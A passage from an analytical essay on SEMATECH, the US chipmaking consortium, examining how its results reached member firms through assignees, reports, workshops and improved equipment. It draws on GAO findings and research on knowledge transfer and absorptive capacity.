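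After the refocus, an assignee was more likely to return to her firm knowing a few machines very well. She could report how often a machine broke down, which settings worked, and whether it was worth the price. SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model gave members a common way to compare the cost and performance of competing machines. An assignee's knowledge was easier for her firm to use if it bought the machine, because its engineers then worked with the same equipment she had tested.

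It was also less exclusive. Competitors outside SEMATECH could buy the same machine a few months later, so the assignee gave her firm only a temporary advantage. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes the long-term result as a new division of labor, in which the consortium improved the machines everyone used and chipmakers competed on their products.

Secrecy was still a problem, but now it was suppliers who worried. An assignee who evaluated machines from two rival suppliers could easily let slip to one what the other was planning. Some suppliers already distrusted the consortium. Robert Graham, head of the equipment maker Novellus, complained that SEMATECH picked one company for each technology, usually the biggest. Ham and colleagues report that by 1998 SEMATECH did most of its equipment projects at the suppliers' own plants, and the suppliers generally owned the resulting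 intellectual property. That must have left fewer inventions for home firms to claim under the patent rule. An engineer on such a project might also do much of her learning outside Austin, with less chance to talk to people from other chipmakers.

Not every member wanted knowledge about equipment. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris left in 1992 and 1993, and all three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead. Firms with strong processes of their own could use better machines in them, but an engineer who returned as an expert on a machine was a poor substitute for the new process that other firms had joined to get.

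## How results reached the member firms

SEMATECH's planners thought of technology transfer, the movement of results into the members' operations, as something like sales. Mayer wrote in 1989 that the staff responsible for it would resemble a company's marketing arm in size and function. They would learn each member firm's needs from its technology transfer manager, hold training sessions, provide technical support afterwards and check whether the transfer had worked. SEMATECH could not order its members' plants to adopt anything, so it had to persuade the members.

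### The channels

Assignees could pass on results long before they went home. Mayer expected member firms to consult their people in Austin about particular problems, and GAO also described transfer as continuing throughout an assignment. For example, an engineer at a member's plant who found residue on her wafers after etching might call a colleague in Austin who had spent months with the same machine. He could ask what the residue looked like and suggest a cause that nobody had put in a report. Assignees could share almost any kind of knowledge this way except other firms' private recipes, but each mostly served one company and could explain things to only a few people at a time.

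The technical advisory boards gave member firms an overview of SEMATECH's work. SEMATECH sent board members technical documents, and from 1990 its managers tracked every project on a "master deliverables list" of objectives and milestones, such as the date a machine would arrive in Austin. Member firms rated the list and sent back criticism. According to GAO, one firm replied that 36 projects were adequately defined and 15 needed better definition. Such a list helps a company plan its purchases and raise objections in time, but staff can't learn to run a machine from board meetings held a few times a year.

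In 1989 SEMATECH received about five visitors a day from member companies, or about 1,250 over a year of 250 working days. That is about 90 per member if the firms shared the visits equally. Assignees in Austin still outnumbered visitors by about 40 to 1 on an average day. A visitor can watch a machine run and question the people who run it, but only during the visit. Two executives told GAO in 1991 that recent trips to Austin had made their companies' senior managers more confident that SEMATECH could benefit them. Mayer described plans for more thorough exchanges, in which teams of members' engineers would train on SEMATECH's lines or advisers from Austin would go to members' plants.

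Workshops and seminars reached many companies at once. At some of them, engineers who used the same equipment could share some troubleshooting knowledge as well as facts. An engineer who describes a fault to 30 people who use the same machine has a fair chance of finding someone who has already fixed it, provided she knows about the fault by the day of the meeting.

SEMATECH could send reports and videos to everyone cheaply. The National Security Agency, which ran its own fab and had access to SEMATECH's results through the Defense Department, received 35 technical transfer reports between September 1987 and May 1991, according to GAO. Their subjects included equipment installation, gas specifications and vibration monitoring. These subjects suit written reports because a reader can, for example, check a gas supply against a specification without meeting the person who wrote it.

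Documents are also easy to copy. SEMATECH planned to encrypt its online data and to give proprietary information only to people who needed it. A poster at its headquarters read "Loose Lips Sink Chips."

Finally, a firm could buy the improved equipment. Mayer noted that much of chipmaking technology is built into the machines and materials, so the buyer benefits from the engineering without having to learn it. Texas Instruments reported that a new clamp for holding wafers in Applied Materials' tungsten machines had halved the defects on the wafers. According to SEMATECH's cost model, improvements to a Genus tungsten machine saved over $2 million a year for each machine in full use. The buyer still had to fit the machine into its own production sequence.

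### The fab design of November 1988

SEMATECH's first big delivery to its members was the design of its own fab. Planning began in California in 1987, when three assignees with experience planning and building fabs held more than 20 workshops with member companies, equipment makers and materials suppliers. Builders then converted the Austin warehouse in 32 weeks, according to SEMATECH's former facilities director, while a similar plant typically took two years.

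On November 28, 1988, days after the building was largely complete, SEMATECH opened a three-day workshop for more than 200 people from the 14 members and the Defense Department. Each member received a full set of documents, including blueprints, specifications, manuals, schedules and construction logs. These ranged from the pipes for liquids and gases to the grading of the site and the roof. Firms could order extra copies from a catalog. The participants also toured the fab.

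Afterwards SEMATECH sent the members an 11-hour video of the workshop and written answers to 194 questions. That was almost one question per attendee, even though the attendees had just received a complete set of plans. Most of the members' questions were about construction costs, equipment specifications, safety and the environment, and a written answer on subjects like these can be nearly as good as a conversation.

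The participants mainly complained about organization. They wanted a more detailed and better rehearsed tour, more time for questions after each talk, and printed material in advance so they could prepare, all of which SEMATECH could have provided without lending out any engineers.

SEMATECH officials told GAO in 1989 that six members planned to replicate the technology in new or upgraded fabs and that all 14 would use some aspects of it. The claim about all 14 is weak because a firm that copied one detail of the gas piping would count. The claim about the six is more specific, but it concerns plans and came from the consortium rather than the firms. By early 1991, two of the seven executives GAO interviewed said their companies had used the design and construction methods in building new fabs. This is better evidence, and the small number isn't surprising because firms rarely build fabs.

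Timing also limited what the Defense Department got from the package. The National Security Agency had approved the plans for a new fab at Fort Meade, Maryland, before the documents came out. An agency official told GAO that the agency had still benefited indirectly, because its construction contractor, National Semiconductor, was a SEMATECH member.

The workshop was not a clean test of how much members could learn from documents alone, because many had already contributed to the design in the planning workshops. Mayer reported that IBM engineers had studied the Austin fab while designing their own plant, and that assignees who had worked on the fab had already taken practical knowledge back to their firms. Someone at one of those firms with a question about a blueprint could probably ask a colleague who had seen the fab being built.

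The package could not include everything that made the construction fast. Mayer attributes the speed partly to the existing building, a slack local construction market, and crews who worked two ten-hour shifts a day, seven days a week. The designer also set up an office on the site to deal with changes quickly. A member that used the same blueprints on an empty lot in a city with a busy construction market could not expect to finish in 32 weeks.

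SEMATECH also had little experience running the fab when it held the workshop in November, though it could tell its members how to build one. The clean room was not certified as Class 1, which allows about one particle of half a micron or larger per cubic foot of air, until December 23.

### What seven executives told GAO

GAO interviewed seven of the 14 members of the Executive Technical Advisory Board between October 1990 and March 1991 and published their answers in May 1991. Five said "people-to-people interaction" through assignees was the most effective way to transfer technology. One preferred workshops and seminars, including the equipment users' groups and studies of competitors. The other preferred reports that provided documentation.

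All seven said SEMATECH's results had helped improve their companies' operations, and they named what their companies had adopted. GAO did not say how each result reached them, so the last column of this table is an inference from what the result consists of.

| What firms adopted | Executives who cited it | What a firm needs in order to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for evaluating and improving equipment, especially equipment qualification | 4 | A written procedure, and judgement in planning tests and reading the results |
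| Fab design and construction methods | 2 | Plans, specifications and a builder |
| Tools and methods for controlling defects and managing yield | 2 | The tools, and skill in tracing a defect to its cause |
| Virtually all the machines in SEMATECH's equipment improvement program | 1 | The money to buy them and engineers to install them |
| A factory-modeling system and production metrics | No count given | Software and clear definitions |
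| A system that uses ozone to control bacteria in a fab's water | No count given | The equipment and its instructions |
| GCA's AutoStep stepper, a machine that projects circuit patterns onto wafers | No count given | The machine and trained operators |

### Designs, machines and judgement

Written designs and better machines can reach firms without the help of assignees. This is true of the fab design, the water system and the improved equipment, and mostly true of the factory model and production metrics. It is also true of the cost-of-ownership model for comparing machines. At least eight of the 13 member firms that answered GAO's questions in 1992 had adopted that model, and more than 100 suppliers had asked for the software, though most of those suppliers can't have had anyone working in Austin.

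Equipment qualification, which means showing that a new machine performs as it should before a factory relies on it, is harder to pass on to member firms. In SEMATECH's version, engineers run statistically designed experiments, varying the settings according to a plan, to find the best operating point. They then put the machine through a marathon run to measure what it can do. SEMATECH could write all of this down, and one member told GAO it had adopted both steps. But an engineer still needs tacit knowledge to choose which settings to vary and, if the results start to drift on the third day, to decide whether the cause is a worn part, a bad batch of chemicals or a faulty gauge.

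SEMATECH's members praised a "wafer-sleuth" system that automatically tracked wafers and analyzed the data. A system like this can show that most of the bad wafers went through the same machine, but someone still has to find out what is wrong with the machine. Buying the system would not necessarily make a company any better at that.

The executives' answers fit this distinction fairly well. The results they cited most often were methods for evaluating equipment, which rely heavily on judgement, and most of them thought assignees were the best channel. But GAO did not connect the two answers, so some firms may have learned the qualification method mainly from a manual.

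Documents were more useful in SEMATECH's case than the teaching notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Knowledge Management* allow. The notes describe documentation as at best an auxiliary part of technology transfer and moving people as the method that works best. GAO interviewed executives at ten chipmakers outside the consortium, most of which had stayed out because of the dues. Four of the executives said SEMATECH could help them most with information about its research or access to its seminars, workshops and technical papers.

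Smilor and Gibson (1991), in *Technology transfer in multi-organizational environments*, studied another research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. They identified four central influences on transfer: communication, distance, motivation and equivocality. Equivocality is roughly how much room for interpretation a technology leaves. A blueprint leaves little, so it can be sent by mail. An assignee helps most with something more open to interpretation, such as an odd test result, because he can sit next to the person who has to interpret it.

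The channels often worked together, most clearly at the government's own fabs. The National Security Agency and a Navy research center were among the first to receive GCA's advanced XLS stepper. Both had lent people to the SEMATECH project that developed it, and by 1992 those people were overseeing lithography with the new machines. The Navy center also planned to use SEMATECH's qualification method and its process for the stepper, which GAO reported would substantially reduce the time and cost of bringing it into production.

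The seven executives GAO questioned were partly judging their own work when they rated the assignee program "very effective" overall, because their board helped to set SEMATECH's projects and pressed its managers when important ones fell behind. Their lists of adopted results deserve more trust, because a colleague could check whether a particular stepper was on the factory floor. But GAO did not report how widely each firm used the results, and a company could truthfully say it had "incorporated" a method that it used on one line in one plant.

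Loyalty to SEMATECH is less likely to explain the executives' preference for assignees, since they helped oversee the workshops and reports too. They may have ranked assignees first because they knew their own assignees personally and could remember what one had done for them more easily than they could remember a useful report.

SEMATECH's results may also have been unusually easy to transfer. Gover (1993), in *Analysis of US semiconductor collaboration*, argued that most American research consortia had looked for revolutionary advances and had trouble getting their work to their members. Gover considered SEMATECH the exception because it helped its members make continuous improvements. A factory can usually use a more reliable version of a machine it already owns, whether or not it learns about the improvement from an assignee. So SEMATECH's better record doesn't by itself show that assignees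 were the reason.

Firms' later actions are probably better evidence of how much they valued assignees than their statements to auditors. When SEMATECH set up the International 300 mm Initiative in 1995, the participating companies paid for all of it. Ham and colleagues report that the initiative copied the assignee system to help information flow back to the companies, and that assignees filled about 90 percent of its technical posts. Its main job was to test machines, and much of what it learned could have gone into a report. Borrowed staff were also convenient for a project originally planned to last only 18 months, but the companies were still willing to give up their own engineers when they could have paid for outside ones.

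## What happened when assignees went home

The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) expected assignees to carry "technical and practical knowledge back to parent firms". To do that, an engineer had to return to the firm that had sent her, stay there, and get a job where her new knowledge was useful. GAO twice collected figures on people who had left Austin. These figures give some idea of where assignees went and how they felt about their time away, but little idea of how they used what they had learned.

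### The first 41 to leave

At GAO's request, SEMATECH went through its records on the 41 assignees who had left by June 30, 1989.

| Why the assignee left | Number |
|---|---|
| Completed the assignment and returned to the home firm | 12 |
| Belonged to the California start-up team and had said they would leave if SEMATECH moved away | 9 |
| Was on a temporary assignment | 8 |
| Retired or resigned from the home firm | 8 |
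| Went back to the home firm because they did not fit in | 3 |
| Left early for a job that the home firm offered | 1 |

Only 12 of the 41 (29 percent) had served their term and gone home as planned. But the nine people from the start-up team had never agreed to live in Texas, and the eight on temporary assignments had not come for a normal tour. Of the other 24, 16 returned to their home firms and eight left those firms.

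A third of them were lost, but the count was taken too early to be a fair test. SEMATECH moved onto its Austin site in April 1988, so an engineer who started a two-year term there would not have finished until the spring of 1990. The count included everyone who had quit early but missed most of those who would serve a full term, because they were still at work. About 240 people had been assignees by the autumn of 1989, and the eight who retired or resigned were about 3 percent of them. GAO wrote that a more meaningful assessment would have to wait at least another year.

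The records also combine retirements and resignations. A firm loses an engineer's knowledge either way, but only a resignation could mean that a competitor had hired her. GAO did not report where the people who resigned went.

The only evidence about the jobs assignees returned to comes from a senior assignee, who told GAO that four people had returned to his company and that all four had moved into positions he considered career advancements. This is encouraging, but it is one manager's opinion of his own employer.

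### Nineteen of 79

The second group is more useful because its members had finished their tours and returned to their firms. GAO interviewed 19 of the 79 assignees who did so between June 1990 and mid-May 1991. Fourteen rated their time at SEMATECH valuable or very valuable, and 13 gave the same rating to its effect on their advancement at their companies. Almost all said they would accept the assignment if they had to decide again.

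Fourteen out of 19 is 74 percent. If GAO had drawn the 19 at random, the 95 percent interval, the range of true figures reasonably compatible with that result, would run from about 51 to 88 percent. Allowing for GAO having spoken to nearly a quarter of the whole group narrows it slightly, to about 54 to 87 percent. Sixty-eight percent thought the tour had helped them get ahead in their careers, with an interval of about 46 to 85 percent, so the share among all returners could be below half.

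GAO did not say how it chose the 19, although it had explained its selections in its 1989 and 1991 reports. If it spoke to those who were easiest to reach, it probably missed people who had since left their companies. Without any assumption about the selection, the responses show only that between 14 and 74 of the 79 (18 to 94 percent) found the tour valuable.

The 79 were also a favorable group to sample from, since they had all finished their tours and gone home. That excluded anyone who had resigned because the home firm had nothing good to offer. Even so, nearly all of the 19 were willing to go again, and they must have included most of the five who did not call the tour valuable. Few of the people GAO reached seem to have regretted going to Austin.

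None of this measures whether returning assignees used what they had learned. An engineer who enjoyed her two years and was promoted to a job in purchasing would have improved GAO's figures, even if she never worked with an etching machine again. One who resented missing a promotion would have worsened them, even if his firm gained more from the program because he changed how his plant tested every new machine.

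Many of the 79 also went home before SEMATECH had finished much work they could take with them. According to GAO's 1991 fact sheet, SEMATECH had completed only nine projects by February of that year, and most of the rest were due in late 1991 and 1992. An engineer whose two years ended in 1990 might know a machine's faults well but leave before anyone had fixed them. Her firm might then have to wait until it built a new fab to install the improved version. Even a well-designed survey in 1991 might have found little use of SEMATECH's results simply because it came too soon.

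All seven executives GAO interviewed for the fact sheet believed the experience would make assignees more valuable to their companies. One explained that working with engineers from other firms gave assignees a broader perspective, which would lead to better decisions back at their own companies. This benefit is plausible and doesn't depend on any project being finished, but the executives were predicting it, and GAO did not later check whether it occurred.

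GAO's account of the government staff who went home to oversee the new stepper is more specific than any of its evidence about the 19.

### Promotions and departures

William Spencer, SEMATECH's former chief executive, thought the best people would come only if they saw a way to advance their careers. He told the National Academies that companies had to be persuaded to give returning assignees a promotion, a bonus or some other recognition. He said companies that didn't tended to lose their best people to competitors, who knew who they were and wanted to hire them.

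A tour in Austin probably increased that danger. An assignee worked every day with employees of rival chipmakers, who could see how good she was. Her boss at home had not supervised her for two years, so a competitor might have known her current ability better than her own company did. Meanwhile, someone else had taken over her old work, and the colleagues who stayed behind had been there when promotions came up. If the firm gave her back her old job at her old grade, a rival could offer her more and still pay her less than she was worth.

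Job offers from other employers would go mostly to the assignees who had impressed people, so a firm that treated all its returning assignees with indifference would keep the ones who had learned least. SEMATECH's no-hire rule did not prevent this, because it restricted hiring only by SEMATECH.

If an engineer left for another American chipmaker, the loss would matter less to the government than to the firm that had sent her, because her knowledge stayed in the industry that SEMATECH was meant to strengthen. The firm had gone without her for two years and then lost her to a competitor, which gave it a good reason to send someone less valuable next time.

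Spencer gave no figures, and he was speaking almost 20 years after most of these people went home. He had also depended on member firms for staff, so he had an interest in persuading them to treat returners well. GAO's numbers aren't enough to show whether he was right. A proper test would compare the share of people who left their firms among returners who were promoted, returners who weren't, and similar engineers who never went to Austin. Still, his explanation fits the way skilled people usually change jobs, and as chief executive he would have heard complaints from firms that lost returners.

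A bad return could also hurt recruitment, as SEMATECH's chief administrative officer had suggested to GAO. An engineer who saw a talented colleague come back to a dull job would be less likely to apply, especially if she had good prospects where she was. The firm would then have to send weaker candidates, who would probably learn less and bring less back. Its managers would then see even less reason to reward the next group.

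The same process could also help the program. One senior assignee told GAO that good assignees helped attract other good ones. In 1992 GAO reported that the involvement of members' senior executives had encouraged technical employees to apply. An engineer could reasonably expect an executive who helped oversee SEMATECH to value time spent there.

These effects would take years to appear. People who applied in 1988 had almost no returning assignees to judge by, because the first large groups went home in 1990 and 1991. Assignees' share of the technical staff did not fall noticeably then, but each firm was paying dues and so had a reason to keep filling its places even if its best engineers had stopped applying.

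### A larger study of returners

A limited search found no dissertation or survey that followed SEMATECH's assignees after they went home. Benzmiller's dissertation is about the consortium's relationship with DARPA. Two more promising leads are John Horrigan's 1996 dissertation on cooperation among competitors in research consortia and Browning and Shetler's book-length history. The National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003) lists both among its sources on SEMATECH's history.

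The evidence is better for people who worked abroad and then went home. For *Activating brokerage* (2014), Dan Wang surveyed people who had worked in the United States on J-1 visas, which let foreigners work for an American company for a limited time. (This is not the Wang who wrote *SEMATECH Revisited* with Flamm.) One nonprofit had sponsored all 11,434 of them between 1997 and 2011, as interns or trainees aged 21 to 35 on visas lasting 3 to 24 months. Wang received 4,183 replies and interviewed 161 of the respondents. After excluding those still in the United States and those with missing data, Wang analyzed 3,012 people.

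Wang asked respondents whether they had ever shared knowledge based on their work in the United States and, if so, whether their company had adopted any of their suggestions as a routine procedure or repeated practice. Wang counted a transfer as successful only if both answers were yes. GAO had not asked about use. About two-thirds of the returners, 2,033 people, had shared something, and about two-thirds of those saw a suggestion adopted, for an overall success rate of 45 percent.

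Columbia Business School's *The Expat's Dilemma* (2014), a popular article on the same research, claims that an overwhelming majority found little opportunity to share what they had learned. That is hard to reconcile with two-thirds having shared something.

Wang's main explanation was "embeddedness", which is how involved a person was in working life in a given country. Wang gave each person two scores from 0 to 5 for each country. The breadth score, *b*, was based on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had attended conferences or had at least weekly contact with coworkers. The depth score, *d*, was based on measures such as years of work and how often the person talked to colleagues. The combined score was √(*b*² + *d*²), so someone with a breadth of 3 and a depth of 4 scored 5.

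For a typical returner with a 45 percent chance of success, a one-standard-deviation increase in American embeddedness added about 4 percentage points to that chance, and the same increase in home-country embeddedness added about 6. American embeddedness added nearly 10 points for people with strong ties at home but made almost no difference for people with weak ones. Deep experience abroad was of little use to people who didn't know how things worked at home or whose colleagues there had no particular reason to trust them.

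Trust seems to have mattered most when colleagues decided whether to adopt a suggestion. Home ties predicted adoption significantly better than American ties did. A returner called Jorge wanted to raise safety standards at a building-materials company in Mexico that had never held formal meetings about them. He told Wang that the main challenge was convincing his bosses and coworkers that he was right.

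Returners who succeeded often had to change what they brought back. Columbia Business School describes a Mexican construction manager who had used an American scheduling system and was told, "That's not how we do it here." American building crews worked on separate tasks, while Mexican crews overlapped and depended more on one another's timing. She changed the software so everyone could see everyone else's schedule, which improved coordination and reduced delays.

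All these answers are self-reported, and a talkative person might both make more contacts and claim more successes. Wang checked for this with more than 600 respondents who were still working in the United States. If personality explained the results, home-country ties should have predicted success for this group too, but those ties didn't. This makes the finding more convincing but doesn't prove that stronger ties cause more transfer.

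### How far it applies to assignees

Assignees had several advantages over most of Wang's returners. They were experienced engineers, whereas Wang studied interns and trainees, and they went back to the same employer and industry. Wang found that American embeddedness added nearly 10 points when a returner's two employers were in the same industry, compared with about 5 when they weren't.

Columbia Business School's *Reversing the Brain Drain* (2013), another article on Wang's research, reports that most people who work abroad are free agents who have to manage their own return. It adds that temporary assignment programs work well because the firm makes clear that it wants returning employees to share what they learned. The article gives no success rate, but a rate above 45 percent for assignees would not be surprising.

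Studies of staff whom companies send abroad are a closer match in this respect. *The bridging role of expatriates and inpatriates* (2016) summarizes a survey of multinational companies' subsidiaries, some of which employed former "inpatriates", people who had worked at headquarters and then returned. Their presence was more strongly related to knowledge transfer to and from headquarters than the presence of expatriates was. However, headquarters and a subsidiary belong to the same company, so inpatriates did not have to work out what they could safely tell a competitor.

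The wider research on company postings doesn't support a confident prediction either. Renshaw, Parry and Dickmann (2024), in *Exploring the organizational value of international assignments*, call the evidence on the value of these postings to organizations "mixed and contradictory". They argue that researchers should assess the value to the home and host organizations separately. The distinction matters for SEMATECH because an assignee could do excellent work in Austin and still be of little use to her home firm afterwards.

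Wang's finding about ties on both sides probably applies to assignees too. It supports the member firm that wanted assignees to have a good internal network before they went to Austin. It also suggests a drawback to telling engineers to listen and not talk, because an assignee who kept to herself would have formed weaker ties in Austin and had less to offer her home plant, even if everyone there trusted her.

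The study also offers some support for Spencer's worry. According to Columbia Business School, the returners who were best at transferring knowledge were also the most likely to want to go back to the United States long term. Their American contacts helped them succeed at home but also drew them away. Having many friends at other chipmakers could have affected an assignee in much the same way.

Wang found that American embeddedness improved a returner's chance of success only when nobody else at the workplace had American experience. In that case, a one-standard-deviation increase added about 11 percentage points. Columbia Business School's 2013 article claims that firms with a single returner were much more likely to adopt her knowledge. That goes further than the paper, where the presence of other returners had no significant effect by itself. The 2014 article even advises managers to group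 returners together.

The number of successful transfers per returner is the wrong measure for a chipmaker deciding how many engineers to send to Austin. A Bulgarian software engineer called Viktor told Wang that after working at Google he had little new to offer his team in Sofia, because colleagues who had also worked abroad were already used to the same testing procedures. Viktor transferred nothing, but his employer already had what it needed. Similarly, in a member firm with dozens of former assignees, the later ones could have added little because the earlier ones had already passed on what they learned.

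## Why some member firms absorbed less than others

An assignee could return to her firm with valuable knowledge and still change little there if her colleagues couldn't use it. In 1989, Mayer had worried about the members' differing "absorptive capabilities". A year later, *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) addressed the same concern with a theory of why some firms learn more than others from the same outside source.

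### What a firm has to know already

Cohen and Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows, because people learn by connecting new facts to old ones. They cited an experiment in which students who knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, an engineer who has spent years tuning etching machines will get more out of a report on a new one than a colleague who has never used such machines.

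Firms pick up much of this knowledge as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing. Cohen and Levinthal pointed out that leaks of knowledge to rivals, which economists often expect to reduce research, can also encourage it, since a firm needs its own experts to use what leaks from other firms. They compared research spending, as a share of sales, across American manufacturing businesses. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, which includes chips, firms spent more where knowledge leaked more easily. The result fell just short of statistical significance under another method, and they did not consider it a direct test of their theory. Because it concerns research budgets, it is also only indirect evidence about what firms learn from a consortium.

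A firm also needs what researchers call gatekeepers, people who follow outside work and translate it for colleagues who can use it. Those colleagues must know enough to understand the explanation. A SEMATECH assignee was a sort of gatekeeper who worked at the outside source itself. Cohen and Levinthal thought that relying on a few gatekeepers works badly when a technology is changing fast and nobody can tell which news will matter, or to whom. A firm then does better with many employees in touch with outside sources.

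Absorptive capacity is hard to build quickly through hiring because new employees take a long time to learn how a firm works. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can easily lose this capacity and may then fail to recognize the next important development. Catching up becomes more expensive the longer it waits. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout".

They also advised that a member of a joint research venture has to invest in-house, beyond the cost of taking part, if it wants to use the results. By this reasoning, a chipmaker that cut its own process research to pay its SEMATECH dues could have ended up learning less. They expected improvements fully built into equipment to spread faster than those that demand expertise from the user. If so, SEMATECH's turn toward equipment in 1989 should have made its results easier for technically weaker members to use.

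### Two assignees or 38

In March 1991 one member firm had 2 assignees in Austin and another had 38. Cohen and Levinthal's theory has fairly clear implications for both firms, although they did not write about SEMATECH.

The firm with 38 assignees could see much more of SEMATECH's work, which then consisted of 54 projects, than the firm with two. If each assignee worked on one project and the firms spread their people at random, any given project would have had a 51 percent chance of including someone from the larger group and a 4 percent chance of including someone from the smaller one.

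A firm with two assignees could try to put them on the two projects it cared about most, so it should have done reasonably well on needs it could foresee. It was more likely to miss unexpected findings, such as a fault that engineers on another project found in a machine the firm owned. Sociable assignees could learn a good deal about other projects over lunch, but they would know much less about them than about their own.

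With two-year terms, about one assignee a year returned to the small firm and about 19 to the large one. If the small firm's returning assignee resigned, the firm lost everything it had gained from that year's returning assignees.

Small firms, though, may have lent more people relative to their size. Under the dues formula, a firm with $100 million in semiconductor sales owed $1 million a year and one with $3 billion owed $15 million. If the smaller firm had 2 assignees and the larger had 38, the smaller had one for every $50 million of sales and the larger one for every $79 million. An assignee returning to a small firm might also know everyone who ran its only plant.

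A large firm had to spread what its returning assignees had learned across several plants, which could be hard. One member told GAO in 1992 that each of its fabs used a different customized system for tracking wafers and collecting data, which limited what the fabs could share with one another. Even 38 assignees might have done little for a firm's other plants if they all returned to the same one.

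The large firm might also have had less to learn. *Development of Absorptive Capacity over Time and across Boundaries* (Omidvar, Edler and Malik, 2017) describes earlier research which found that two firms learn less from each other when their knowledge is either too similar or too different. IBM could understand almost anything SEMATECH produced but already knew a lot of it. A technically weaker member had more to gain but might not have had the engineers to use it.

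The theory therefore suggests that the firm with 38 assignees not only benefited more than the firm with two but also adopted a wider range of results. The firm with two would mostly have adopted results its own assignees understood well, along with improvements built into machines. To test this, researchers would need to know what each firm adopted and how many assignees it had. GAO reported that the number of assignees ranged from 2 to 38 but did not give each firm's number.

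### What the members reported in 1992

GAO came closest to a firm-by-firm comparison in 1992, when it asked all 14 original members in writing how they judged the overall return on their investment and received 13 replies.

| Overall return, by the firm's own account | Member firms | Details they gave |
|---|---|---|
| Broke even or better | Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR | NCR had introduced new technology 9 to 12 months sooner. Advanced Micro Devices expected to get back twice its future annual investment. |
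| Broke even or better for the first time in 1991, counting that year alone | AT&T, Texas Instruments | |
| Less than expected | Harris, LSI Logic | Both had preferred SEMATECH's original plan to improve manufacturing methods. |
| No overall answer | Digital Equipment, Intel, Rockwell | All three gave examples of benefits. |
| No reply | Micron | It had recently announced that it planned to withdraw. |

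These answers don't follow the size of the firm or the strength of its research in any simple way. AT&T owned Bell Labs, which Cohen and Levinthal used as an example of research that works because the researchers know the company's problems. Yet AT&T did not break even in any year until 1991. NCR, by contrast, reported one of the most specific benefits on the list. It paid about 1 percent of its semiconductor sales in dues, so under the formula those sales were between $100 million and $1.5 billion, and NCR was not one of the largest firms, whose dues had reached the $15 million limit.

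However, return on investment is a poor measure of absorptive capacity. A firm with excellent engineers might use every result and still gain little because it already knew most of them, while a weaker firm might struggle to use most results but recover its investment from one. The firms also estimated their own returns, and GAO didn't report that they used a common method. One firm said it was hard to put a number on benefits such as better relations with suppliers.

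The firms were also writing while Congress was considering whether to fund SEMATECH beyond 1992, and most of them wanted the funding to continue, so the criticism from Harris and LSI Logic is more credible than the praise from the others. NCR's claim is fairly believable because it gives a specific amount of time, while Advanced Micro Devices' estimate is a forecast that relied partly on work on future factories.

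Firms' use of one particular result would be better evidence. Up to five of the 13 member firms had apparently not adopted SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model by mid-1992, although any of them could have run it without building or buying anything expensive. GAO did not name these firms, so we can't tell whether they were the ones with the fewest assignees. They might already have had good cost models of their own.

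### Waiting for a new fab

Sometimes a firm understood a new machine but had nowhere to install it. GAO reported in 1991 that members found SEMATECH's technology useful at different times, and that a company might have to wait until it built a new fab to use it. A member made the same point in its written reply in 1992.

Chipmakers couldn't build a new fab every time SEMATECH finished a machine. Intel told GAO that equipment and facilities had cost $200 million for the memory chips of 1987–88 and would cost $720 million for the generation expected in 1993–94. An industry executive quoted by Ham and colleagues recalled that a fab built in the mid-1980s was expected to last nearly ten years.

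Suppose one firm has a single fab, which it replaces every ten years, and another has five fabs and replaces one every two years. An assignee who returns at a random moment will wait an average of five years for the next new fab at the first firm, but only one year at the second. In five years she might forget details or change jobs, and suppliers would probably have replaced the machine she knew. The one-fab firm would look slow to adopt new equipment even if its engineers were just as capable and eager.

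The adoptions that members described in 1992 fit this explanation. Digital Equipment planned to install an advanced stepper from GCA, a supplier that SEMATECH supported, in its new facility. Motorola had originally expected to buy most of the equipment for its new MOS-11 fab abroad, but almost 80 percent of it was going to be American. Intel planned to buy $150 million more from American suppliers than it otherwise would have, and those suppliers would provide over half of the equipment in its new or upgraded facilities.

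GAO interviewed seven executives for its 1991 fact sheet, and their companies differed in how far they had moved toward buying American equipment. Two said their companies were considering American machines that they would not have considered before SEMATECH. A third company had put off a purchase for three of its fabs so it could evaluate an improved American machine. Three others had not yet changed their plans but probably would, and the last already bought 90 percent of its equipment from American firms. None of the executives described an order that had already changed, so counting only changed orders might have made all seven companies look unreceptive, even the one that had the least room to change because it already bought mostly American equipment.

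Members also tested some machines in their existing fabs. SEMATECH bought 14 of GCA's AutoStep steppers and placed them on the production lines of four members, which could buy them after the tests. IBM bought all four of its machines for $2.3 million. Advanced Micro Devices leased two and returned two, and GAO thought Motorola and National Semiconductor would probably buy theirs.

This is a rare case where several members tried the same machine and then had to decide whether to keep it. But SEMATECH had invited every member to apply and chose these four based on their proposals, so the least prepared firms were probably not among them. Returning two steppers also doesn't show that Advanced Micro Devices learned little from them, since it may have needed only two.

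### Managers who were willing to listen

Even a firm with a suitable plant and capable engineers needed managers who would let those engineers make changes. An engineer might return from SEMATECH convinced that her plant should test its machines differently, but she usually couldn't stop production for a week to do it. Receptivity, a firm's willingness and practical readiness to use outside results, is therefore broader than the technical knowledge that Cohen and Levinthal emphasized.

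Senior executives could help with this. The two executives who told GAO that visits to Austin had raised their top managers' confidence were describing a change in willingness. In 1992 GAO concluded that senior executives' commitment had been critical in getting member firms to change how they dealt with suppliers. A process engineer could hardly have made that change alone, since it involved telling suppliers about the company's plans and how well their machines were performing. Five of the seven executives in the 1991 fact sheet said their companies had already taken steps to improve relationships with suppliers.

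The visits plausibly had an effect, but the evidence is weak. Neither of the two executives pointed to a machine or method that their company had adopted because of a visit. Managers who flew to Austin may have been more interested to begin with. To test this, GAO would have needed to compare what firms adopted before and after visits, or firms whose managers visited with firms whose managers did not.

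An unwilling firm is also hard to tell from one that doesn't understand what it is being offered. Engineers sometimes dismiss an idea because it came from outside, which is known in industry as the "not-invented-here" syndrome. Cohen and Levinthal argued that this can be a symptom of low absorptive capacity. If an idea is too far from what a group knows, the group can't see its value, and their refusal looks like stubbornness. Even a very skilled group can have this trouble if its members have all learned the same things in the same way. In such a case, a colleague who could explain the idea would help much more than an executive's order to cooperate.

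### Why three members left

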